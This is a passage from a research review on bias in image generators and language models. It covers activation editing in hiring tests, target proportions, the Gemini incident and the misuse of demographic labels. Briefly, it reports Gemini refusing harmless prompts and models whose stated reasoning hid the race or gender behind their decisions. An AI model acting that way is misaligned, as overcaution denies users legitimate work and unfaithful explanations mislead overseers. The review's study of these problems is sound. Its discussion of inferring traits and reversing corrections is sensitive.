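The part in brackets removes everything along the group directions in *U*. The program then adds the chosen group's direction *s*, with a strength α taken from prompts that name that group.

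The table shows some of the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 pictures per occupation. The ideal share is 50%.

| Measure | Original | Fair Diffusion | Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women among chief executives | 3.0% | 45.2% | 19.0% | 48.3% |
| Women among pilots | 15.0% | 73.9% | 26.0% | 41.6% |
| Women among technicians | 0.7% | 55.3% | 16.8% | 37.5% |
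| Men among nurses | 0.7% | 16.2% | 20.8% | 43.2% |
| Average distance from 50%, eight occupations | 40.3 points | 16.7 points | 26.4 points | 5.1 points |

The average distance from an even split fell by 87%. It fell by about 80% on two newer generators, SDXL and SANA. For prompts with several people, it fell by only 48% on SANA, probably because the check applies to the whole picture and can't treat two people differently.

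When the prompt asked for a man, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew one 99.5% of the time with the check and at most 73% of the time without it.

Image quality hardly changed, but the researchers measured it using general captions. Many of these captions don't mention people or already state their gender, so there was less to correct than there would be with portraits.

| Method | What it needs to know about groups | Generators tested | Gender bias before and after | Main cost |
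|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairImagen | Prompts labelled by group | Stable Diffusion 3 | Fairness score 0.167 → 0.56 (ideal 1) | Slightly lower image quality |
| Text Embedding Steering | Descriptions of each group, compared with pictures by CLIP | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | Imbalance 0.85 → 0.26 on version 2.1 (ideal 0) | About 12 times slower |
| EquiSteer | 126 pairs of prompts for gender, 210 for each race | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, SDXL, SANA | Distance from even split 0.403 → 0.051 on version 1.5 (ideal 0) | Little measured loss of quality |

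These bias scores use different scales and different occupations, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. *EquiSteer* compares its method directly with FairImagen, using SDXL and FairImagen's style of prompt. With FairImagen, the total was about 10 percentage points from an even split, but the average occupation was still 37 points away. FairImagen had reduced representation bias but left most of the association bias. With EquiSteer, the total was less than 1 point from an even split, and the average occupation was 17 points away.

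Published comparisons also disagree about how well a given method works. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning reduced gender bias by 66% in their own test, 48% in the Text Embedding Steering paper and 34% in the EquiSteer paper. The three tests used different occupations, prompts and classifiers. In each test, the paper's own method performed best, so an independent comparison would be more convincing than any of these figures.

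### Removing an attribute direction from a language model

A language model also represents each word as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called activations. To find an attribute direction, a researcher runs the model on texts about two groups, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The average activation is (8, 6) for job applications with white-associated names and (4, 3) for those with Black-associated names. The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so dividing it by 5 gives the direction *u* = (0.8, 0.6).

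To measure how far an activation lies along *u*, the researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. The averages give 8 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.6 = 10 and 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5, so the midpoint *b* is 7.5. The correction moves every activation *v* to that midpoint:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

One applicant's file might produce (5, 10) with a white-associated name and (1, 7) with a Black-associated one. These lie at 10 and 5 along *u*. The correction moves the first back by 2.5 and the second forward by 2.5, so both become (3, 8.5). The rest of the model then receives the same numbers whichever name the applicant has. The correction doesn't change information at right angles to *u*, which might include the applicant's experience.

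A simpler correction removes the whole component along *u*, which would turn both activations into (−3, 4). The two files would still match, but that activation is far from anything the model normally processes, so the correction could damage the model's other abilities.

### The hiring experiment

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this kind of editing on hiring decisions. They used real résumés from IT workers, changed the names to signal race and gender, and had language models decide whom to interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder of discrimination law.

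When the prompt contained little other information, the instructions seemed to work, and the differences in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the same models now showed differences of up to 12 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

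The gaps favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. They remained when Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity taken from Meta's careers page, so those phrases cannot fully explain them.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first. They returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for that test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the instruction. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés depended on the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

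Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four downloadable models. They calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial scenarios, scaled them to account for how much each activation normally varies, and applied the correction to every word at every layer. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1.

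The correction also worked when the résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black university, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black universities, and editing removed most of that gap. This is good evidence that the directions represent more than names, since Karvonen and Marks had calculated them from other texts that didn't mention these affiliations. The universities also differ in prestige, but editing a direction for race would be unlikely to remove a preference based only on prestige.

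Moving the component to the midpoint lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. Removing the whole component damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

An employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude through the internet can't make this correction, because only the company running the model has access to its activations. The experiment also covered only two racial groups and two genders, and most of the prompts had no detailed job description. Karvonen and Marks cite an earlier attempt to erase race from two smaller models. It roughly halved the bias but worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. Such editing may also be less necessary now, since Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable gap between names in newer models.

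### What linear removal leaves behind

The correction makes the averages of two groups equal along one direction. If the averages are equal in every direction, a linear classifier, which adds up the numbers with fixed weights, can't predict the group from them any better than a constant guess. Karvonen and Marks cite a method called LEACE that makes the averages exactly equal in every direction. But a neural network can also combine the numbers in non-linear ways, such as by multiplying them, so it may still be able to predict the group.

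Suppose the activations for group A are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for group B are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have an average of (0, 0), so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction to remove, and no straight line separates the groups. But multiplying the two numbers in each activation gives 1 for group A and −1 for group B. A later layer could learn to compute something similar and treat the groups differently.

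Fu and colleagues found signs of this in FairImagen. When they kept more dimensions of the embedding, pictures matched the prompts better but bias tended to return. They attribute the returning bias to non-linear traces. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the projection penalises group differences without removing them completely.

Removing an attribute also achieves less in an image generator than in a hiring tool. A hiring model can work without information about gender because hiring decisions shouldn't depend on it. But a picture of an engineer has to show somebody, and a generator that receives no information about gender may draw a man by default. This is probably why FairImagen and EquiSteer both add a group's direction after removing the original signal.

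### Can a correction work without labels?

Some recent methods reportedly need no attribute labels. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) describes one that can control any attribute a developer can put into words, including some that no labelled dataset covers, such as red hair.

The developer writes a sentence for each group, such as "a photo of a young person" and "a photo of an old person", and a neutral one, "a photo of a person". SigLIP 2, the encoder that Google DeepMind trained on partly balanced data, turns the sentences into embeddings. Subtracting the neutral embedding from each group's embedding gives a direction for that group.

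SigLIP 2 works poorly on noisy pictures, so d'Audiffret and colleagues train a small network, called an adapter, to predict the finished picture's embedding from the generator's activations. They train it once for each generator, without attribute labels. At each step, the program assigns every picture in a batch to a group so that the group sizes match the target, choosing the assignment that best fits how the pictures already look. It then pushes each picture towards its group. Pushing too hard makes the pictures look alike, with every face looking straight at the camera, so the program also rewards unusual pictures.

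The table compares the results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with published figures for two methods that use labels. DiffLens uses labelled images to find the parts of the network that carry an attribute. The scores measure distance from equal proportions, so lower is better.

| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
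| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| Debias Anything | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

Labels still gave much better results for gender. Debias Anything was more consistent across the three attributes, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model in the table probably corrected only gender and race, since Shen and colleagues came very close to their age target when they trained a model to meet one.

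The claim to need no labels is true only in the narrow sense that the developer doesn't label any pictures. SigLIP 2 learned from billions of captioned images, and whoever wrote a caption such as "an old man on a bench" in effect labelled the person's age and gender. d'Audiffret and colleagues themselves describe the directions as a classifier. Text Embedding Steering relies on CLIP in the same way.

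The encoder's mistakes therefore affect the correction. If SigLIP 2 associates nursing with women, the program may underestimate how male a picture of a male nurse looks. *EquiSteer* found that CLIP often failed to recognise some racial groups, so a program that relied on CLIP to balance those groups would inherit the error. d'Audiffret and colleagues acknowledge that their encoder is biased. They also report that male nurses remain hard to produce, because Stable Diffusion rarely draws them and the method can only push towards pictures the generator can make.

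Checking the result also involves labels. d'Audiffret and colleagues measured the group proportions with classifiers trained on labelled faces. They tried different strengths for the correction because only a narrow range works well, and in one comparison they adjusted the strength until the measured bias was close to a rival method's. A developer without any labels could run the program but would struggle to choose its settings.

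One earlier method sorts a generator's pictures into clusters and balances the clusters, so the developer doesn't have to name an attribute. But the developer also can't choose which attribute the clusters represent, and someone has to look at the pictures to find out whether the method has balanced gender, age or background colour.

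## What proportions should a corrected model produce?

A developer who can correct a model still has to choose a target distribution. When asked for a doctor, Stable Diffusion drew nine men for every woman. *LightFair* (2025), which describes a way to correct the text encoder, reports steering the pictures for that prompt towards 70% men and, separately, towards 30% men. A developer can use attribute labels to measure how far the pictures are from either target, but not to decide which target is right.

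Researchers often choose equal proportions without much discussion. For example, the method in *EquiSteer* can target any proportions, but the experiments use equal ones.

### What each target means for 100 pictures

Software developers are a useful example because their gender and racial mix differs so much from that of other American workers. The table shows how many of 100 pictures of a developer would include each group, based on 2025 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The figures for the training data are instead those that Seshadri and colleagues found for engineers in Stable Diffusion's data.

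| Target | Women | White | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| US software developers | 20 | 52 | 5 | 40 | 6 |
| All US workers | 47 | 76 | 13 | 8 | 20 |
| Training data (engineers) | 25 or 10 | – | – | – | – |
| User's choice | Any | Any | Any | Any | Any |

In the official figures, Hispanic people also count towards a racial group, so those rows don't add up to 100. The equal-shares row treats the four groups as separate.

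Equal shares require no statistics and give every group the same visibility. Some evidence suggests that visibility matters. *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which skewed image search results changed people's beliefs about how many women work in a job. It also cites studies in which role models who defied a stereotype made people more confident and motivated.

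However, the size of an equal share depends on the list of groups. With FairFace's seven racial categories, each group would get about 14 pictures instead of 25. Equal shares can also reduce the number of people from a minority. Here, Asian developers would fall from 40 to 25.

Matching the present workforce accurately shows who does the job. But it also repeats the effects of past discrimination, and van der Linden and colleagues warn that this can make inequality seem natural. Many users would also see only men. If 20% of the pictures show women, someone who requests four will see no women 41% of the time (0.8⁴), compared with 6% if half showed women.

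A developer who uses population shares instead avoids copying the effects of barriers to a particular job, but has to choose a population. In the United States, 8% of workers are Asian, while about 60% of the world's people live in Asia.

Using the training data's proportions as the target has the advantage of correcting only the distortions that filtering or training added. OpenAI used this target when it repaired DALL-E 2's filters. But those proportions are hard to determine. The table gives two figures for women, and the lower one leaves out captions that mention gender. This target can also increase bias. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of designers were less skewed by gender than its training data, so restoring the data's proportions would make them more skewed.

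The choice between equal shares and workforce shares matters less when an occupation is already balanced. Women make up 48% of American scientists, so the two targets are almost the same. Yet Gupta and Brown found that only 1–18% of the scientists drawn by four versions of Stable Diffusion were women. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) found that image generators almost always exaggerated men's share of majority-male jobs. People who disagree about the target could therefore agree that these generators should draw more women in most such jobs.

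### Letting the user choose

In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) argue that every target expresses a value judgement, and they leave the choice to the user. Someone who wants pictures of a doctor can choose equal shares, real statistics for a country or the world, or their own proportions. If the user chooses statistics, GPT-4o provides the figures, along with sources and a confidence score. Their program then writes a prompt for each group and divides the pictures among the prompts, so a group with a 20% share gets 10 of 50 pictures. It also records the target so others can check the pictures against it.

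Nizam and Davis measure the error as

Σ (*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>)²,

where *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the target share of group *i* and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> its share of the pictures. They tested 30 occupations with equal weight on each demographic group, then compared the skin tones with an even split between light, medium and dark. The average error fell from 0.129 to 0.030. In high-status jobs such as doctor, the share of people with dark skin rose from under 2% to 30%.

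Two earlier methods overcorrected badly in the same test. One of them, EntiGen, produced dark skin for 78% of the people in high-status jobs and 93% of those in low-status jobs. Nizam and Davis think this happens because captions mention dark skin more often than light skin, so a prompt for a dark-skinned doctor has a strong effect while a prompt for a light-skinned one changes little.

They don't treat every real statistic as a suitable target. For "a person suspected of a crime", they reject US arrest records because these partly reflect where and whom the police choose to arrest. Their program uses equal shares of six skin types instead. This is a reasonable choice, but employment figures also reflect past decisions about whom to hire, so deciding which statistics to accept is a value judgement.

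GPT-4o's statistics may also be wrong, as Nizam and Davis acknowledge. Many users will never open a settings menu, so the developer still has to choose a default.

### An audit of 1.5 million fictional workers

Van der Linden and colleagues examined the proportions that language models produce when nobody specifies a target. They had GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium write more than 1.5 million profiles of fictional American workers in 41 occupations, then compared the profiles with official figures for 2023.

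On average, the share of white workers was 31 percentage points too low and the share of Black workers 9 points too low. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and the share of Asian workers 12 points too high. Black people make up only about 13% of American workers, so a 9-point shortfall would leave out roughly two thirds of them.

The white shortfall is probably exaggerated. Official statistics also count most Hispanic workers as white, but the models gave more than one racial or ethnic label to fewer than 1% of the fictional workers, so a Hispanic character usually didn't count as white. The four differences add up to −11 points, whereas they would roughly cancel out if both sources had put each person in one group.

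In a typical occupation, GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral gave at least 99% of the workers the same gender, while Gemini did so for 89%.

Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that safety measures in some models overcorrect for gender. In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, most of the fictional workers had the opposite gender from most real ones, and in 20 of these the fictional workers were mostly women. Gemini made 85% of software developers and 78% of engineers women, compared with 20% and 15% in the official figures.

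That explanation is plausible for Gemini's engineers, but the audit didn't compare any model before and after safety training. All four models also made most chefs women, although only 23% of American chefs are. Shared training text could explain this. In the other 137 combinations, the models matched the workforce's majority gender and often exaggerated the majority. A deliberate diversity policy would be unlikely to reduce the number of Black workers or make nearly every housekeeper Hispanic, as all four models did.

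The audit also includes a case where few people would want a model to match reality. Across the occupations with suitable data, the real median pay gap in favour of men was $7,592 a year, while the median gap in three of the four models was zero. Matching the real gap would mean giving fictional women lower salaries than fictional men.

### DALL-E 2 and Gemini

In July 2022, OpenAI made a system-level change to how DALL-E 2 handled prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". The stated aim was to reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately, which is a population target.

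In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. Since the rate after the change can't exceed 100%, the rate before it must have been at most about 8%. OpenAI published neither rate, and a set of images can look diverse without matching the world's population.

Google applied such a correction too widely in its Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, about three weeks after Gemini began generating pictures of people, users started sharing historically false ones. Gizmodo's *google says it got it wrong over its ai imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as well as an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google then paused all generation of images of people.

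Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who requests football players or someone walking a dog may well want variety. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan doesn't attribute either problem to labels in the training data.

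On this account, Google's main mistake was applying variety to the wrong prompts, whatever proportions it chose. Exempting only prompts that explicitly state a race or gender wouldn't have prevented this. OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 2, as the company described it, would also have applied variety to "a Viking", because that prompt states neither.

### When treating groups alike is wrong

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) see the Gemini pictures as one symptom of a wider problem. They define difference awareness as a model's ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. They reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 would give a perfect score to a model that ignored group differences.

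They wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The groups should be treated differently in half of the questions and alike in the other half. Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, meaning that the answers depend on facts. One descriptive question asks which item a clothing shop that bans headwear could make an applicant remove, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law generally requires employers to accommodate religious practice.

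The other four benchmarks are normative, meaning their answers depend on values. One question is who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party, a member of the Lakota tribe or a white American.

The scores come from counting the answers in six categories:

| Type of question | Picks one group | Picks the other group | Treats them alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups should differ | *A* (correct) | *B* | *C* |
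| Groups should be treated alike | *D* | *E* | *F* (correct) |

DiffAware = *A* / (*A* + *B* + *C*)

CtxtAware = *A* / (*A* + *D* + *E*)

DiffAware measures how often the model picks the correct group on questions where groups should differ. CtxtAware falls when the model also picks a group on questions where they should not. Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where groups should differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 questions where they should not. Its DiffAware score is 600 / 1,000 = 0.6, and its CtxtAware score is 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75. Random guessing would give one third on both.

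Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 on earlier fairness tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new tests. More capable models tended to score better on CtxtAware but not on DiffAware.

Adding common debiasing instructions to the prompts of three larger models usually made the models worse. One of the four instructions stated that the law forbids considering any protected characteristic. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, especially on the normative questions. The exception was a benchmark about which religious groups could more reasonably seek asylum. Models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer to neither gender. Instructions that encouraged difference awareness raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

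In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful explanation, that models may recognise the differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They therefore had each model first decide whether the groups should be treated differently, then answer the question. Across ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and the four normative benchmarks, this gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations. But a model can raise its DiffAware score by favouring one group more often, so this result alone doesn't show better judgement. Even when the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first step, the final decisions sometimes didn't improve.

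The scores also depend heavily on the prompt's wording. In *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), one small model's DiffAware score on offensive phrases ranged from 0.015 to 0.444 across 22 versions of the prompt. Some of the drop that Wang and colleagues found could therefore come from adding text to the prompt, regardless of its content, although this is unlikely to explain a fall across nearly every benchmark.

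A deeper limitation of the normative benchmarks is that they treat contested views as correct answers. One contains questions on whether more effort should go into increasing the representation of Black or white Americans in a given job. Black people make up 6.6% of US postsecondary teachers and 12.7% of all workers, so the benchmark's correct answer for that job is Black Americans. An opponent of affirmative action could accept these figures and still answer that neither group needs extra effort. Wang and colleagues recognise this and advise users to select only the benchmarks whose values they share.

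### Do diversity targets distort the truth?

Many critics of Gemini saw its pictures as political. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024). Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described images that often played down or left out white people. The same concern has since influenced US rules on ideological bias in government AI.

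The serious version of this objection is that people use these systems to learn about the world, so a company misleads them if it adjusts the answers to fit its idea of a fair society, usually without disclosing that it has done so. The company also chooses whom to show by race, which many people consider wrong in itself. Gemini's fictional workforce supports the complaint about accuracy, since someone who relied on it would think women dominate software development.

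Defenders of correction reply that an uncorrected model isn't a neutral record either. Stable Diffusion's shortage of female scientists, for example, reflects which pictures people put online, how they captioned them and which ones the developers kept. A developer who leaves the model alone therefore also accepts distorted proportions.

This reply refutes the claim that leaving a model alone is neutral, but it doesn't justify equal shares. Someone who objects to the missing women scientists because the output is inaccurate should want the model to show 48% women among scientists and 20% among software developers.

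Much of the disagreement depends on the kind of request. If a user wants to see Viking raiders or a typical group of American developers, historical evidence or employment figures should determine the answer, and the critics are right that a diversity target would distort it. But if a user requests "a firefighter" for a school poster, no race or gender is factually correct. Wang and colleagues consider such requests underspecified, because the user hasn't said whether the image should show the world as it is or as it should be.

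For these requests, they recommend involving the user. Their example is Google Translate, which gives both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor" for a Turkish sentence that leaves the gender open. An image generator could similarly offer a varied set and let the user narrow it. If the developer also published the default target, users would know what proportions the model was meant to produce, though they might still disagree with them.

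## How can the same attributes be used to discriminate, and what limits the risk?

Measuring bias against a group and discriminating against it both require a way to tell who belongs to it. A company could make a model's answers depend on the user's group, or reuse the labels from a bias audit to profile people. Someone could steal stored labels or demand them in court, and a developer could use a bias-correction method to push a model towards an unfair target. Some of these things have happened, while others are hypothetical.

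### Treating users differently by group

Companies treated people differently by group long before chatbots existed. Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe how insurers justified charging some people more by citing the higher statistical risk of their demographic group. They also mention that Facebook inferred its users' "ethnic affinity". Advertisers could choose their audience by these categories, and in 2016 ProPublica reporters bought a housing advert that excluded users with African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinities.

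There seems to be no documented case of a developer deliberately building a chatbot to disadvantage a group. But chatbots already give different advice to different groups, apparently without anyone intending it. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) asked four models to advise job candidates who were identical except for a male or female name and matching pronouns. In 80,000 queries, the models recommended a target salary and ranked 25 terms the candidate could negotiate.

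All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also gave men and women different priorities. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that a term tended to rank higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means higher for men.

| Term to negotiate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
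| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

The prompts contained nothing about children or the candidate's preferences. When 500 American adults rated the same terms, the ones they associated with caregiving were mostly those the models ranked higher for women (correlation 0.71). In an earlier experiment with open-ended questions and a stated gender, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women.

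Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable difference between names when newer models judged detailed files. The results may differ because a model giving advice has to infer what the person wants, and it can use a stereotype to do so. Born and colleagues used only names associated with white people and didn't test whether users follow the advice. A woman who wants to work from home might find the ranking helpful. The salary gap is harder to defend, since nothing suggests that women want to be paid less.

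Medical advice can also vary by group. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that Llama 3's answers to Black and white users differed significantly on slightly under half of the medical questions, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Llama 3 was more likely to advise Black users to seek medical attention, which could protect some of them and lead others to make unnecessary visits.

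### Reusing an audit's labels

Nobody appears to have documented a company using a classifier from a bias audit to profile people, but organisations have reused similar tools for new purposes. Andrus and Villeneuve describe PATTERN, a tool the US government developed in 2019 from prisoners' demographic data and criminal histories to estimate their risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020, the government told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although nobody had collected the data for that purpose.

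A classifier used in an audit would be at least as easy to reuse. The classifier that labelled perceived race in LAION-400M takes a picture of a person as input, and that picture could come from a job application or a security camera.

### Leaks and seizures

Governments have used population records to harm a group. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans from the 1940 census, including block-by-block counts for some cities. The army used them to help remove about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry to camps. In 1943, the bureau also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson later documented both disclosures. The block counts contained no names, so data can still be used to harm a group even after names are removed.

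In 2025, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), whose job is to fight discrimination, subpoenaed the University of Pennsylvania during an investigation into antisemitism. It wanted lists of members of Jewish campus groups and of employees in the Jewish Studies programme, according to *US agency drops bid to force Penn to provide names* (Wiessner, 2026). The agency argued that it needed the names to contact people who had been exposed to antisemitism. Penn refused to provide personal information, citing confidentiality, but offered to tell employees about the investigation.

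A judge ordered Penn to comply with the subpoena in March 2026, then paused the order while Penn appealed. For several months, whether the contact details stayed private depended on a court. The agency dropped the subpoena in July, and Penn said it had disclosed none of the details. A faculty group later won an appeal that cancelled the judge's order, according to Unglesbee (2026), in *AAUP gets order over Jewish employee records at Penn 'off the books'*.

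In another case, officials at Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, did share data. Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, reports from court filings that they improperly gave data about millions of people to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which passed it to the data company Palantir. A federal judge has limited the use of Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, but Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* describes the judge as unsure how the limits should apply to people who came to the United States as children and have temporary protection from deportation.

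An audit's labels would be the same kind of record as these and could attract the same demands, although none of these records came from research on bias.

### Running a correction backwards

Most correction methods push a model towards whatever target the developer enters. In the earlier reweighting example, a target of 50% men gave each picture of a female engineer a weight of 2.5. With a target of 95% men, the same formula gives each of those pictures a weight of 0.25, so the generator would learn to draw very few female engineers. *LightFair* has already steered pictures of doctors towards a majority of either gender.

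The risk that someone will use protected attributes to discriminate has been argued but not yet demonstrated. Using them this way may also add little to what people can already do. Anyone who wants pictures of white men can ask for them, and Fu and colleagues found that naming the group in the prompt worked better than their correction.

Fine-tuning a model toward an unfair target would be harder to notice, because the model would produce that target without any instruction in the prompt. This matters more for a hiring tool than for an image generator. Karvonen and Marks moved the activations for different races to a common midpoint. An employer with access to the model could instead move them apart, and applicants would have difficulty detecting this because they would see only their own rejections.

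### What language models infer from ordinary text

Someone who wants to discriminate may not need labels, because proxies reveal attributes. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of how much language models can infer. They took 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and labelled up to eight traits for each person by reading the comments. They then had nine models guess the same traits. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 85.5% overall, with 97.8% for sex, 86.2% for location and 62.5% for income.

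These figures measure agreement with human readers, not with the people who wrote the comments. They cover only the traits that the readers felt fairly sure about. The test used 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight traits and 520 people, and only 40 of those used concerned income. So GPT-4 could usually match a careful reader when the comments contained enough clues, but the test doesn't show how often it would be right about a random user.

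However, GPT-4 was much faster and cheaper than the readers, who spent about 112 hours labelling. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model needed 1/240 of the time (roughly half an hour) and 1/100 of the money. Its accuracy on location fell only to about 55% when place names and other identifying details were removed from the comments.

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated traits such as their age, gender or religion, then used Llama 3.3 70B to predict each user's traits from the remaining messages. They compared these predictions with what users reported about themselves.

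| Group | Number of users | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Users in India | 456 | 95% |
| Users in Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Users in Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Users in Pakistan | 190 | 53% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |

The model guessed gender correctly about 76% of the time overall, only 10 percentage points better than always guessing "man" (66%). It did much better on country, with about 81% accuracy compared with 43% for always guessing India. But the filter didn't target place names, so some histories may have mentioned local cities.

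Many of the errors followed stereotypes. In its explanations, the model used technical questions as a sign of being male, fluent English as a sign of being American and modern interests as a sign of being young. When it named a country outside the four in the study, it chose the United States or Britain 91% of the time.

Income was again difficult to guess. For 212 Indian users who had reported their income, the model's F1 score was 0.56 with ChatGPT histories and 0.62 with Google searches. F1 combines how often the guesses are right with how many members of each group the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), models guessed people's traits from the adverts those people saw. The models did at least as well as human guessers overall, but both the models and the humans struggled with income.

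Race may also be hard to infer from conversation. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B mostly guessed "White" unless the user had stated their race. Llama 3.1 8B is a small, older model, so a stronger one might do better.

### Do labels add any risk?

These results support the argument that collecting labels adds little risk, because a model can infer the same traits anyway. A system can also disadvantage a group without inferring anything about individuals. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, had three language models recommend 10 posts from sets of 100. The posts came from 1,000 people who had reported their traits in a survey.

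When given only the text of the posts, all three models recommended Black authors less often than their share of the posts, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Men were overrepresented by 11.5 points when the models were told to pick controversial posts, but hardly at all when they were told to pick popular ones. The choices changed little when Pagan and colleagues added the authors' race, gender, income and other traits to a prompt that already included likes and follower counts.

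So labels added little in a system that nobody had told to discriminate. The experiment didn't test what someone who wanted to harm a group could do with them. For that person, a label is useful to the extent that it is better than a guess.

The LAION-400M labels cover about 200 million pictures of people, so anyone who has them can search for a group immediately. This scale matters less than it might seem, because a government or a large company could run its own classifier without the labels. They save the most effort for people who couldn't afford to do that.

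Whether an attribute is linked to a named person matters more. The EEOC could have guessed which of Penn's employees were Jewish from their surnames, but it went to court to get lists. A guess about a pseudonymous account is even less useful to someone trying to find its owner, although the protection pseudonymity gives is weakening. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to real identities at scale, using only publicly available tools.

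Self-reported labels are also more accurate than a model's guesses. Suppose an employer has 1,000 staff, 50 of whom belong to a religious minority, and a model guesses membership correctly for 90% of both members and non-members. It will flag 45 members and 95 non-members, so only about a third of those flagged belong to the group. A self-reported list would be almost entirely correct, which makes it far more dangerous to the group.

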